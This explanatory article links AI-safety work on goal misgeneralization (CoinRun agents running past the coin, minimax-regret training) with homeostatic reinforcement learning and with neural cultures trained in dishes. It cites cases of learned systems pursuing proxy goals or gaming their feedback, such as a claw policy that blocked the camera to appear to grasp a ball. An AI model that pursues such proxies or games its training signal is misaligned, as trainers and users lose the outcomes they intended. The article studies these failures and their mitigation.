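# Built-in homeostatic drives and goal misgeneralization in biological and hybrid learners

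## What is goal misgeneralization, and what is a homeostatic drive?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its trainer did not intend, even though the feedback during training was correct. The term dates from 2022 and comes from research on AI safety, where the first demonstrations used software agents playing simple video games. The homeostatic drive is a much older idea from physiology and psychology. A living body keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar near preferred values, and a departure from those values pushes the animal to act. Neurons also regulate themselves, even in a dish, by bringing their activity back towards a typical level. Researchers now train neurons in dishes to do tasks, so this self-regulation might act as a goal of its own and compete with the trainer's.

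A robot experiment from Tokyo shows the problem on a small scale. In *Neural Autopoiesis*, Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020) took cells from the cortex of rat embryos, grew them on a chip in networks of at most 110 cells, and connected the networks to a small wheeled robot in a walled arena. When the robot came near a wall, the chip sent electrical pulses to two neurons, and the pulses became more frequent as the robot got closer. The firing of twenty other neurons set the wheels' speed, so the network could end the pulses by steering away. It became markedly faster at this in two of five runs, but in the other three it did not, and its response to the pulses faded.

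In those three runs, the trainer wanted the network to steer. A network that damps its response to the pulses has in a sense dealt with them without steering, which could reflect an objective of the tissue's own, something like keeping disturbance out. The network could also have simply failed to learn a hard task, or perhaps the training was at fault because pulses near a wall never amounted to an instruction to steer. Choosing between these readings requires definitions, and the most precise ones available come from machine learning.

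### A learner with the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is just a number. The action helps to determine the next state, and the cycle repeats. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, the sum of rewards to come, with later rewards usually counting for a little less:

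V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where π is the policy and γ lies between 0 and 1.

Training only favours policies that scored well in the situations the agent encountered, and does not copy the reward function into the agent.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for an agent that is trained on some reward R, the intended objective, and then faces a change in its environment. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now earns little reward "because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". This different reward, R′, is the agent's behavioural objective.

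The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a platform game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies, when it gets the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but getting the coin and going right had produced exactly the same reward in every training level.

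Raw scores can mislead here because an agent can reach the coin without pursuing it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a blind policy that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. That 3.63-point difference is about what one might expect from an agent that has learned not to die on the way, and the recordings include an agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a neater control by making the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed.

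The agent could have learned to pursue the end wall or simply to move right. The training method uses two components, an actor that picks the actions and a critic that estimates the reward to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then let the character pass through the wall. The actor kept going right in all 114 cases, away from the spot where the critic's estimates were highest. So one agent contained two different wrong goals, a possibility to consider when the learner is part tissue and part software.

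Low reward does not by itself reveal a goal, and the formal version of the definition therefore includes a test for goal-directed behaviour. The test compares two explanations of an observed path. On one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function. On the other, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over its candidates:

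P(path | agent) = Σ over reward functions R of P(path | R) × prior weight of R

P(path | device) = Σ over rules d of P(path | d) × prior weight of d

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is, on average, more likely to be an agent's than not. This test worked well in a small grid world. It gave a 0.9999 probability that paths to the goal's old location were an agent's, but only 0.07 for the paths of a policy that had memorised one route and wandered when off it. In large environments, the calculations become intractable. Applying the test to a dish of neurons would also require choosing which reward functions to consider.

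Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without referring to rewards, and their definition covers any learning system. They call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system's behaviour in a new setting is consistent with some other goal but not the intended one, even though the system is capable of achieving the intended one. The main difference from Langosco and colleagues' definition is this capability requirement, which theirs lacks. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable if a little tuning would produce the intended behaviour much faster than learning from scratch. If a system could not have reached the coin, they would call its failure one of capability, however purposeful its behaviour looked.

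Neither definition requires an inner "desire" or a stored representation of the goal, so both are easier to apply to neural tissue, where nobody knows what either would look like. The difficulty is the capability condition, which requires researchers to show that a culture could have pursued the right goal before they can say it pursued the wrong one.

### Specification failure and incompetence

In a specification failure, the learner's feedback does not match what the trainer wants. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) recounts a standard case in which human supervisors rewarded a policy for grasping a ball with a claw. The policy scored well by learning to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scored badly on the same measure used to train it once the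 coin had moved. Shah and colleagues describe the feedback in goal misgeneralization as underspecified rather than incorrect, because several goals fit it equally well.

The line between goal misgeneralization and a faulty specification can be hard to draw. Shah and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained from human ratings and that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the ratings had favoured harmless answers, the model had misgeneralized. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training and may have preferred this sort of answer, in which case the specification was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The line is even harder to draw for tissue, because it is not obvious which physical event counts as the reward.

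Incompetence is easier to recognise, at least in software. Shah and colleagues describe another agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected so many penalties that it did far worse than an agent moving at random. Ngo and colleagues point out that a better model of the world reduces incompetence in an agent that plans ahead, but can make matters worse if the agent's goal is wrong, because the agent then pursues that goal more competently.

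### Training against the wrong goal

More varied training often helps. In the CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. But the trainer has to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied whether training can automatically find situations where the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to different behavior.

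They call a level distinguishing if pursuing the proxy goal (here, "go right") can reduce the true reward there. Suppose a fraction α of the training levels is distinguishing, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with the misgeneralizing policy.

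Minimax regret training optimizes for the worst case instead of the average. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in levels where the coin is out of the way, so it keeps training on those levels. When the policy can observe the whole level, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, so a policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in any level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy stays within ε of optimal after any shift among the levels in the training space.

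In practice, methods fall short of the theorem. In two of three maze games, ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing; in the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based methods mostly needed far fewer. The strongest version avoided misgeneralization at every non-zero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it required calculating the best possible return exactly. With estimated regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training in one of the games. The approach also assumes that the trainer can produce distinguishing situations and reward the true goal correctly in them. This is easy in a game, but a living culture cannot be trained for 200 million steps.

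### Drives, dishes and hybrids

Homeostasis means keeping an internal variable, such as temperature or firing rate, near a preferred value called its set point. A learner's internal state consists of the current values of all the variables it regulates. A drive is a number that measures how far the internal state is from its set points. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the learner is rewarded when that number falls.

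A culture is a layer of living neurons grown in a dish. Researchers usually make one by separating the cells of a piece of brain and letting them form new connections. They observe and stimulate the cells through a multielectrode array, a chip on which the culture grows. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review by Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that a classic array has 60 electrodes spaced 200 micrometres apart, while a recent high-density one has 26,400 spaced 17.5 micrometres apart, close enough to follow single cells. The review also notes that cultures lack native brain architecture and structured sensory input, and that their spontaneous activity can differ from that of an intact brain. An organoid is a small three-dimensional piece of tissue grown from stem cells. Brain organoids contain several cell types, both neurons and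 supporting glia, and *Neuroengineering Frontiers* describes them as closer to human brain tissue than flat cultures are.

The wiring between tissue and machine matters as much as the tissue. In a closed loop, the tissue's activity changes the stimulation it receives next, as with the robot and the wall, while in an open loop it does not. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* used an open loop, so it presents its results as a study of encoding and decoding and makes no claim about learning. Open-loop experiments can show what tissue responds to but little about what it pursues, because the tissue cannot affect what happens to it.

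A hybrid learner combines living neurons with software, and at least one of the two adapts. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* discusses Brainoware, which sends electrical inputs into a human brain organoid and uses a software layer to decode the responses, for instance to recognise speech. If only the software layer adapts, success at the task is weak evidence about any goal in the tissue.

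### The hypothesis and its tests

The hypothesis is that the self-regulation of living tissue gives animals, cultures and hybrids objectives that compete with the trainer's goal. In CoinRun, the game-playing agent acquired "go right" during training, whereas a drive exists before training starts. The definitions apply wherever the competing goal comes from, and there is some reason to expect a drive to be a strong competitor. Langosco and colleagues expect a proxy to win when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. Their example is humans, who are a product of selection for fitness but care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. Hunger gives an animal feedback for much of the day, while a trainer's reward arrives only occasionally.

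Researchers disagree about whether cultured neural networks have any drive that could compete with a trained goal. Masumori and colleagues suggest that one can regard a culture's avoidance of stimulation as an "intrinsic motivation" arising from the way synapses change. In *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, Chao, Bakkum and Potter (2008) count the lack of "behavioral drives" as an advantage of cultured networks over animals. Neither remark settles the question, because the first is an interpretation, and the second was a premise of work that trained a simulated network.

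A good test of the hypothesis would take a learner that has mastered the trainer's task and put it in a situation where the task and the drive require different actions. If the learner skilfully served the drive, and if changing its internal state (by feeding the animal, say, or altering the culture's firing rate) changed its choice, a competing goal would be the natural explanation. It would count against the hypothesis if the learner lost its skill in the new situation, or if the feedback had rewarded the unwanted behaviour all along.

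Evidence that regulation and training can coexist would also count against this idea. *Random Neuronal Networks show homeostatic regulation of global activity* reports that half an hour of patterned stimulation left persistent changes in specific pathways of cultures while the networks regulated their overall activity, which hints that they can. A failed run doesn't prove much either. In *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*, le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) repeated a well-known training protocol for cultures and found that it worked on average but seemed to do nothing in some experiments. By this standard, the three unsuccessful robot runs are not yet cases of goal misgeneralization, because those networks never learned to steer and so had no steering skill to use toward another goal.

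## How does homeostatic reinforcement learning turn bodily needs into reward?

A drive would compete most directly with a trainer's goal if it supplied a reward of its own. The idea that it does goes back to the American psychologist Clark Hull, who argued in the 1940s that animals learn whatever relieves their needs. Hull's *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949* states that if an animal responds in the presence of a stimulus, and the nerve signals characteristic of a need then die down, that stimulus becomes more likely to evoke the response again. In Hull's system, drive also multiplied the strength of existing habits, so a hungry animal would perform them more readily. His curve for hunger rises to a maximum after about 59 hours without food and then declines as the animal weakens.

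This account, known as drive reduction, had trouble explaining why animals eat, drink or shiver before they are short of anything. Later models of homeostasis treated behaviour like a thermostat, with a deviation triggering a correction such as "go eat", but they left out how the animal learns where food is and how to get it. Reinforcement learning, conversely, explains how an agent learns to collect reward, but a designer decides what the reward is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed to fill both gaps by defining the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it lowers the drive.

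### Reward as a fall in drive

The theory starts with a list of the N variables that a body regulates, such as glucose and temperature. The internal state at time t and the set point are then two points in the same space:

H_t = (h₁,t, h₂,t, …, h_N,t) and H* = (h₁*, h₂*, …, h_N*)

The drive is a kind of distance between them:

D(H_t) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ,t|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are free parameters that control how steeply drive grows with the deviation. An outcome, say a meal, changes the internal state by an amount K_t. Its reward is

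r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) − D(H_t + K_t).

Suppose an animal regulates only its food reserve, with a set point of 10, and n = m = 1, so drive is the distance from 10. At a reserve of 6, the drive is 4. Food worth 3 units brings the reserve to 9 and the drive down to 1, so the reward is 3. If the reserve is at 10, the same food pushes it to 13 and raises the drive from 0 to 3, for a reward of −3. At a reserve of 8, the food overshoots the set point by 1, so the drive falls from 2 to 1 and the reward is 1.

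In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the value of an outcome depends on the learner's internal state, whereas the coin in CoinRun was always worth the same. The learner therefore has to treat its internal state as part of its situation. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011), which presents an earlier version of the theory, notes that this creates too many situations to learn one by one, and that animals seem to take shortcuts. A habit, for instance, stores a value for each action without recording which outcome the value came from. These values go out of date when the animal's needs change, so an animal trained while hungry may keep working for food it no longer needs until new experience corrects the stored values. This has the structure of goal misgeneralization, with drive reduction as the intended objective.

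### Why maximizing this reward stabilizes the body

The central theorem is that a learner collecting as much of this reward as possible also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set point. The proof takes only a few lines. Write D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps, and discount later rewards by γ as before. The sum of discounted rewards along a path is

SDR = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

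Every drive after D₀ appears twice in this sum. D₁ has weight −1 as the end of one step and +γ as the start of the next, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ has weights −γ and +γ², which leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting all the terms gives

SDR = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …) = D₀ − (1 − γ) × SDD,

where SDD is the sum of discounted drives, i.e. of deviations from the set point. The learner cannot change D₀, its starting drive. If γ is less than 1, then 1 − γ is positive, and whatever makes SDR as large as possible makes SDD as small as possible. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero. It also holds for endless paths if the drive stays bounded, because the leftover term shrinks to nothing.

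The argument fails without discounting (γ = 1), because the intermediate drives cancel and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final one. Suppose a learner starts 4 units from its set point and can return by two paths. The drive goes 4, 1, 0 on the direct path and 4, 7, 0 on the detour. With γ = 0.9, the direct path earns 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, while the detour earns −3 + 0.9 × 7 = 3.3. With γ = 1, both earn 4, so the learner has no reason to avoid the detour, even if a deviation of 7 would put its life at risk. The same cancellation matters when a trainer's reward is added to the drive.

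Keramati and Gutkin first presented this as a new explanation of why animals discount the future. An *eLife* reviewer found that bizarre, because an animal whose temperature reaches 45°C dies before it can cool down, and suggested that uncertainty about the future was a more plausible reason. In their published reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation. The theorem still holds, but only as a statement about what this particular reward requires in order to work.

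They also simulated how a learner could avoid lethal states without ever visiting them. A simulated agent started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge, and could raise or lower its internal state by one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Long runs of steps in the same direction are unlikely to begin with, and once the agent has been penalized for a step away from the set point, it becomes less likely to repeat it. Among 100,000 such agents, each run for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. The result depends on danger arriving gradually, so an agent of this kind would have no protection against a single step that killed it.

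### How need changes the value of an outcome

With n = m = 1, a unit of food is worth the same to a starving animal as to a slightly hungry one, which is clearly wrong. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n > m > 1, which makes drive rise faster as a deficit grows. Their 2011 paper has m larger than n, but with one regulated variable that would make food less rewarding to a hungrier animal, so the later condition, n > m > 1, is the one to use. The table gives examples for n = 4 and m = 2, where the drive from a single deficit is its square.

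| Outcome | Food deficit | Water deficit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of food | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 units of food | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 units of food | 10 | 0 | 51 |
| 3 units of food | 4 | 4 | about 6.6 |
| 2 units of food for certain | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 units | 4 | 0 | 8 on average |

Larger doses are more rewarding, and so is the same dose after more deprivation. In experiments where rats have to make more responses for each successive reward, they keep responding longer if the rewards are bigger or the rats are hungrier.

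The water deficit cuts the value of food by more than half, although the food does nothing for thirst. The drive combines all the deficits before taking the root, so relieving one makes less difference when another is large. Keramati and Gutkin compare this effect with findings that calcium deprivation reduces the appetite for phosphorus and that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The effect could also make training harder, since an animal with another pressing need will find the trainer's food less rewarding.

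The last two rows show risk aversion. The gamble and the certain option both give 2 units on average, but each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the chance of 4 units does not make up for the chance of none. In a simulation with two compartments that offered equal average payoffs, the agent learned to prefer the one whose payoffs varied less. These results hold while the animal stays below its set point, beyond which more food is punishing.

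### Acting before the need arrives

Physiologists use the term allostasis for regulation that anticipates a disturbance instead of waiting for it. In one experiment cited in the 2014 paper, Mansfield and Cunningham gave rats daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and preceded each injection with a distinctive cue. The temperature drop was significant on the first day but gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

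Hull's rule does not easily explain this, because a rat at its normal temperature has no drive to reduce, and warming up creates one. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that saw the cue could start a warming response or do nothing, and the ethanol then took effect either way. Doing nothing led to a larger deviation from the set point, which was punished more, so the agent learned to warm up. When the ethanol stopped, the agent overshot its set point, as the rats did.

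The 2011 paper works out how strong such a response should be. Suppose a cue announces cold that will lower body temperature by l degrees, and the animal can first shiver to raise it by k. The temperature goes from normal to k above normal, then to l − k below normal, and then back. Writing D(x) for the drive at a deviation of x, the discounted reward comes to

V = −(1 − γ)[D(k) + γD(l − k)].

Anticipation depends on the shape of the drive as well as on the ability to learn. If drive is the square of the deviation, the animal should raise its temperature in advance by k = γl/(1 + γ), which is about half of the coming drop l when the discount factor γ is close to 1. For a drop of 4 degrees, this means two deviations of 2 degrees instead of one of 4, which roughly halves the total drive. If drive were the plain distance, splitting the deviation would not reduce the total, and with any discounting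 the best response would be not to shiver at all.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the theory, includes a similar simulation in which a bell predicts cold. Before learning, the agent's temperature is consistently too low. After learning, the agent starts shivering when the bell rings, and its temperature settles at about 35.5 degrees.

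In some theories of allostasis, predicting a future demand shifts the set point, and the body responds by reflex. Keramati and Gutkin instead keep the set point fixed and explain anticipation through learning. This implies that an animal could learn an arbitrary anticipatory action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when it sees a signal for cold. Yoshida and colleagues add that a learner may accept a larger deviation now in exchange for smaller ones later. Their example is fever, where a rise in temperature helps to return the immune system to its normal state. Tests for drives in trained animals or cells in a dish therefore shouldn't treat every temporary move away from the set point as a failure of regulation.

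### The problem of taste

Food takes a long time to reach the blood, whereas learning works best when the reward comes straight after the action. Keramati and Gutkin deal with this by assuming that the brain estimates the effect of food from its taste, smell and texture. The reward then uses the estimate, K̂_t, in place of the true effect:

r(H_t, K̂_t) = D(H_t) − D(H_t + K̂_t)

The internal state still changes by the true K_t. This separates what makes an animal seek water from what makes it stop. In an experiment by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or directly into the stomach. Only the animals that received the water by mouth learned to peck the yellow key. But when McFarland varied the proportion of water delivered by each route, the animals stopped pecking after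 the same total amount. The model reproduces both results.

The estimate is also a weak point. Animals are attracted to saccharin although it has no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin state that their theorem holds only if the estimate is right on average. In the terms used for artificial agents, an animal that works for saccharin has a specification failure inside its own body, because its training signal does not match the need.

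They model overeating in a similar way, by adding a bonus T to the reward of very palatable food. If drive is the squared deviation from the set point, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the true nutritional content of a portion. With K = 1 and T = 4, the animal behaves as if its set point were 2 units higher. In the simulation, a food-deprived agent given ordinary food returned to its set point, while one given palatable food settled above it.

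Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that the starting premise of this family of theories is wrong. Part of the evidence is that relief from hunger is a weak reward without taste. Even in studies where rats learned to press a bar for food delivered into the stomach, they earned only about 30% of their normal calories. The estimate from taste can accommodate this result.

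Two other findings are harder to explain. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese, although in Keramati and Gutkin's model the true effect of food is what stops eating. The theory can accommodate this if intravenous calories do not change the variable the dogs were regulating, but it does not specify that variable. Rats also worked to switch on electrodes in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate hunger and thirst, and the same electrodes made them eat, drink or mate. If the current raised a drive, it should have been punishing under the theory. One could argue that the current acted directly on the reward signal and bypassed the drive, but that requires an extra assumption.

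Berridge argues instead that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive, and only secondarily as an unpleasant state to escape. The two views overlap, because deprivation also raises the value of food in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. They differ over anticipation. In the version of the incentive theory that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, the animal multiplies a learned value by its current need. A rat that is still warm has no current need for heat, so it should not respond to a cue for cold. On this point the ethanol experiment supports drive reduction, while the electrode results support the incentive theory.

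### Simulated bodies and robots

In the original model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reaches its set point can stay there forever by doing nothing. A real body, by contrast, constantly uses energy. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) makes time continuous and lets the internal state drift by itself, so the agent has to keep acting. The agent also gets tired and must rest. It senses only how far each variable is from its set point, and starts with no knowledge of how its body or surroundings work. Collecting reward is still equivalent to minimizing deviations in continuous time, and in simulations the agent learned to regulate its internal state.

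Other researchers have combined the theory with deep learning, using large neural networks to choose actions. Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that receive images and control continuous movements. Some of these agents learned whole-body movement without any reward for moving, because they had to move to reach food. Yoshida and colleagues also cite 2024 work that used the approach on a real robot. In a variant by Dulberg and colleagues, each need has its own small learner, and the learners compete to choose the next action. This design was surprisingly efficient in complex environments.

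These systems show that drive reduction can produce complicated and competent behaviour without an external task reward. They are weaker evidence about animals because the researchers wrote the drive into the software.

### Where the set points come from

In a robot, the designer chooses the set points, so the designer's decision about what counts as reward has moved to another place without going away. For animals, Keramati and Gutkin appeal to evolution. They suppose that a species ends up occupying some internal states much more often than others, with probability

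p(H) ∝ e^(−D(H)).

The set point is then the most probable state, and drive measures how improbable the current one is. This explains where set points come from, but not how to find them in a particular animal. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives a more practical constraint: the regulated variables should be ones the agent needs to stay viable and keep functioning.

A deeper objection is that there may be no set points. On the "settling point" view, a stable body weight is just where opposing processes balance, and nothing in the body represents the target. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, because one can write an energy function for the balancing system and call its lowest point the set point. For temperature, they also have a mechanism to point to. The hypothalamus contains both heat-sensitive and heat-insensitive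 neurons, and in the model they cite, the inputs from the two groups balance at 37°C.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning claims that when an animal's deviation from its set point falls, whatever behaviour came before is strengthened. A system can return to its usual state without this kind of learning, as a marble does when it rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. So a neuronal culture whose firing rate returns to its usual level after a disturbance has a drive in the sense needed here only if it also learns from the return.

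### Does the theory explain behaviour or redescribe it?

One *eLife* reviewer called the distance from a set point in an abstract space a "convenient fiction" and doubted that the theory was falsifiable. Another comment was that Keramati and Gutkin had defined reward as a reduction in deviation and then proved that seeking reward reduces deviation. They largely accepted this last point and added the words "within this framework" to the claim. That seems right, because the theorem shows that the definition is coherent, but experiments are needed to test whether animals use anything like it.

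The free parameters are also a worry, because one can choose n and m to produce the four properties and then tune the simulations to the data. Keramati and Gutkin answer that they fitted the ethanol model only to the eight training days, then used the same values to predict what happened when the ethanol stopped and resumed. For the drinking experiment, they likewise fitted the learning data and predicted when the animals would stop. These predictions are a real but modest test, because both data sets already existed.

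The revised paper also lists predictions that rival theories do not share. Many earlier models multiply the size of a reward by the current need, so a larger portion is always better. In the homeostatic theory, a portion's value rises with its size until it overshoots the set point, then falls. The theory also predicts that an animal that must accept one helpful and one harmful outcome will take the helpful one first. If a lever that used to deliver 1 gram of food suddenly delivers 0.125 grams, the theory predicts a brief burst of responses before the animal settles into a new, faster rate. Older thermostat models predict an immediate switch to the new rate.

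Some of the more recent evidence comes from studies of the brain. Grove and colleagues (2022), cited by Yoshida and colleagues, traced a pathway that carries information about fluid balance from the hypothalamus to dopamine neurons, which are widely thought to signal reward. Mice learned to prefer fluids according to how well they rehydrated them, so a drink's effect on the body, and not just its taste, can guide learning. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez et al., 2023) applies the theory to dopamine responses that depend on both the taste of salt and the animal's need for it. Gutkin co-wrote that paper, so it is not an independent test. The findings make it plausible that internal state enters the reward signal, but they do not show that this drive function is a better account than others that also depend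 on need.

Keramati and Gutkin limit the theory to rewards linked to a regulated variable. In 2014 it did not cover novelty or company, and they note that a parent may sacrifice its own stability for its young. Yoshida and colleagues go further and suggest that social contact, and even money, may have set points too. There is some evidence for a social set point in the hypothalamus. But if researchers may add a new set point whenever an animal turns out to want something, the theory can fit any behaviour. A researcher who suspects a drive therefore needs to name the regulated variable before the experiment.

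## When do a built-in drive and a trainer's reward pull apart?

Most animal training rewards the learner with something its body needs. A hungry rat presses a lever for food, and in the homeostatic theory its reward for pressing is only the fall in drive that the food brings. The trainer's goal is not part of that reward, so the task is just a means to food. Suppose a learner regulates only its energy, its drive is its distance from the energy set point, and a task uses 1 unit of energy and brings 4 units of food. At a deficit of 4, doing the task lowers the drive to 1, for a reward of 3. At a deficit of 1, the task carries the learner 2 units past the set point, for a reward of −1, so the learner stops. If a free bowl with the same 4 units is available, a learner with a deficit of 4 will prefer the bowl, which gives a reward of 4. Trainers usually avoid both problems by keeping the learner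 hungry and removing other food.

In the second arrangement, the trainer pays in something the body has no use for, and the learner adds this payment to the fall in drive with some weight w:

total reward = w × trainer's reward + fall in drive

A software designer can write this sum into an agent. Nobody knows whether a brain or a culture adds the two this way, but assuming it does makes the conflict easy to calculate.

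### To work or to eat

Suppose the same learner can either work or eat at each step, and w = 1. Working earns 2 from the trainer and uses 1 unit of energy, which raises the drive by 1, so the net reward is 1. Eating restores 4 units and earns nothing from the trainer. At a deficit x between 0 and 4, eating carries the learner 4 − x units past its set point, so the drive falls by x − (4 − x) = 2x − 4. At larger deficits, the net reward for eating is 4.

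| Energy deficit | Reward for working | Reward for eating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 | work |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | work |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | work |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | eat |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | eat |

A learner that looks one step ahead therefore works below a deficit of 2.5 and eats above it. If the trainer always feeds it when the deficit reaches 2, it will work at every opportunity, and even a record of a million steps will show no exception. But if the food comes late and the deficit reaches 3, the learner will stop working and eat, even though its skill is intact and the trainer's reward is still 2.

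No situation below a deficit of 2.5 is "distinguishing" in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, so training only on those situations gives no signal against a proxy goal, and even a perfect optimizer could end up with either goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a similar lemma, which shows that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

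In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels changed what the agent learned. But letting this learner go hungry during training would only reveal the problem, not remove it, because the drive did not come from training.

The trainer could instead offer a larger reward for working. For a weight w up to 2.5, the learner switches to eating at a deficit of w + 1.5. Above 2.5, working always brings more than the 4 that eating can bring, so the one-step learner works until it starves. This happens because drive is proportional to the deficit. If drive is the square of the deficit, which fits Keramati and Gutkin's conditions better, the learner switches at a deficit of (P + 15)/10, where P is the trainer's reward for a step of work. It starts eating at 1.7 when P = 2 and at 11.5 when P = 100. With the squared drive, a larger reward postpones the conflict, but the learner always stops working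 at some deficit.

Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what counts as feedback. If only the trainer's rewards count, the term fits, because those rewards were correct throughout and the learner is competently pursuing something else. If everything that enters the learner's reward counts, the drive was part of the feedback from the start, and this is a specification failure that training never exposed. The first reading seems better for animals and tissue, where the trainer controls the rewards given in training but not the drive, and the second for software whose designer wrote the drive. Both readings require that the learner can still work. It can at a deficit of 3, but a starving animal may stop working because it is too weak.

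### What planning changes

Foresight does not move the switching point as long as food is always available. Compare working and then eating with eating and then working. Both orders end at the same deficit and collect the same pay. They differ in when the pay arrives and in the drive between the two steps, which is x + 1 if the learner works first and 4 − x if it eats first. In the discounted sum, an intermediate drive has weight −(1 − γ), so the advantage of working first is

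(1 − γ)[2 − (x + 1) + (4 − x)] = (1 − γ)(5 − 2x).

For any discount factor γ below 1, this is positive when the deficit is below 2.5 and negative when it is above 2.5. When γ = 1, the order makes no difference.

Left alone with food, the learner works at deficits of 0, 1 and 2, eats at 3, and then works once more to bring its surplus of 1 back to 0. It works four steps per meal, which keeps its energy in balance. Over a full cycle the changes in drive cancel out, and the learner earns 8 in five steps, or 1.6 per step. No other mix of work and meals earns more in the long run. Never eating earns 1 per step, and eating more often takes time away from work. So a trainer who wanted the learner to last would schedule meals equally often, and the conflict is only about their timing.

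Planning matters more when food is about to disappear. Suppose the learner has a deficit of 1 and can eat now, but can only work for the following three steps, after which the episode ends. A one-step learner works, because eating would earn −2. A planner compares totals over all four steps. Working every time earns 4. Eating first earns −2 but creates a surplus of 3 units, and each step of work then earns 3 because it also brings the learner closer to its set point, for a total of 7. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, eating first earns 5.3 and working every time earns 3.4. The planner therefore eats first, at a deficit where it had always obeyed. Keeping the deficit within the range seen in training doesn't guarantee that such a learner will obey, because a sign that food will run out can change its behaviour.

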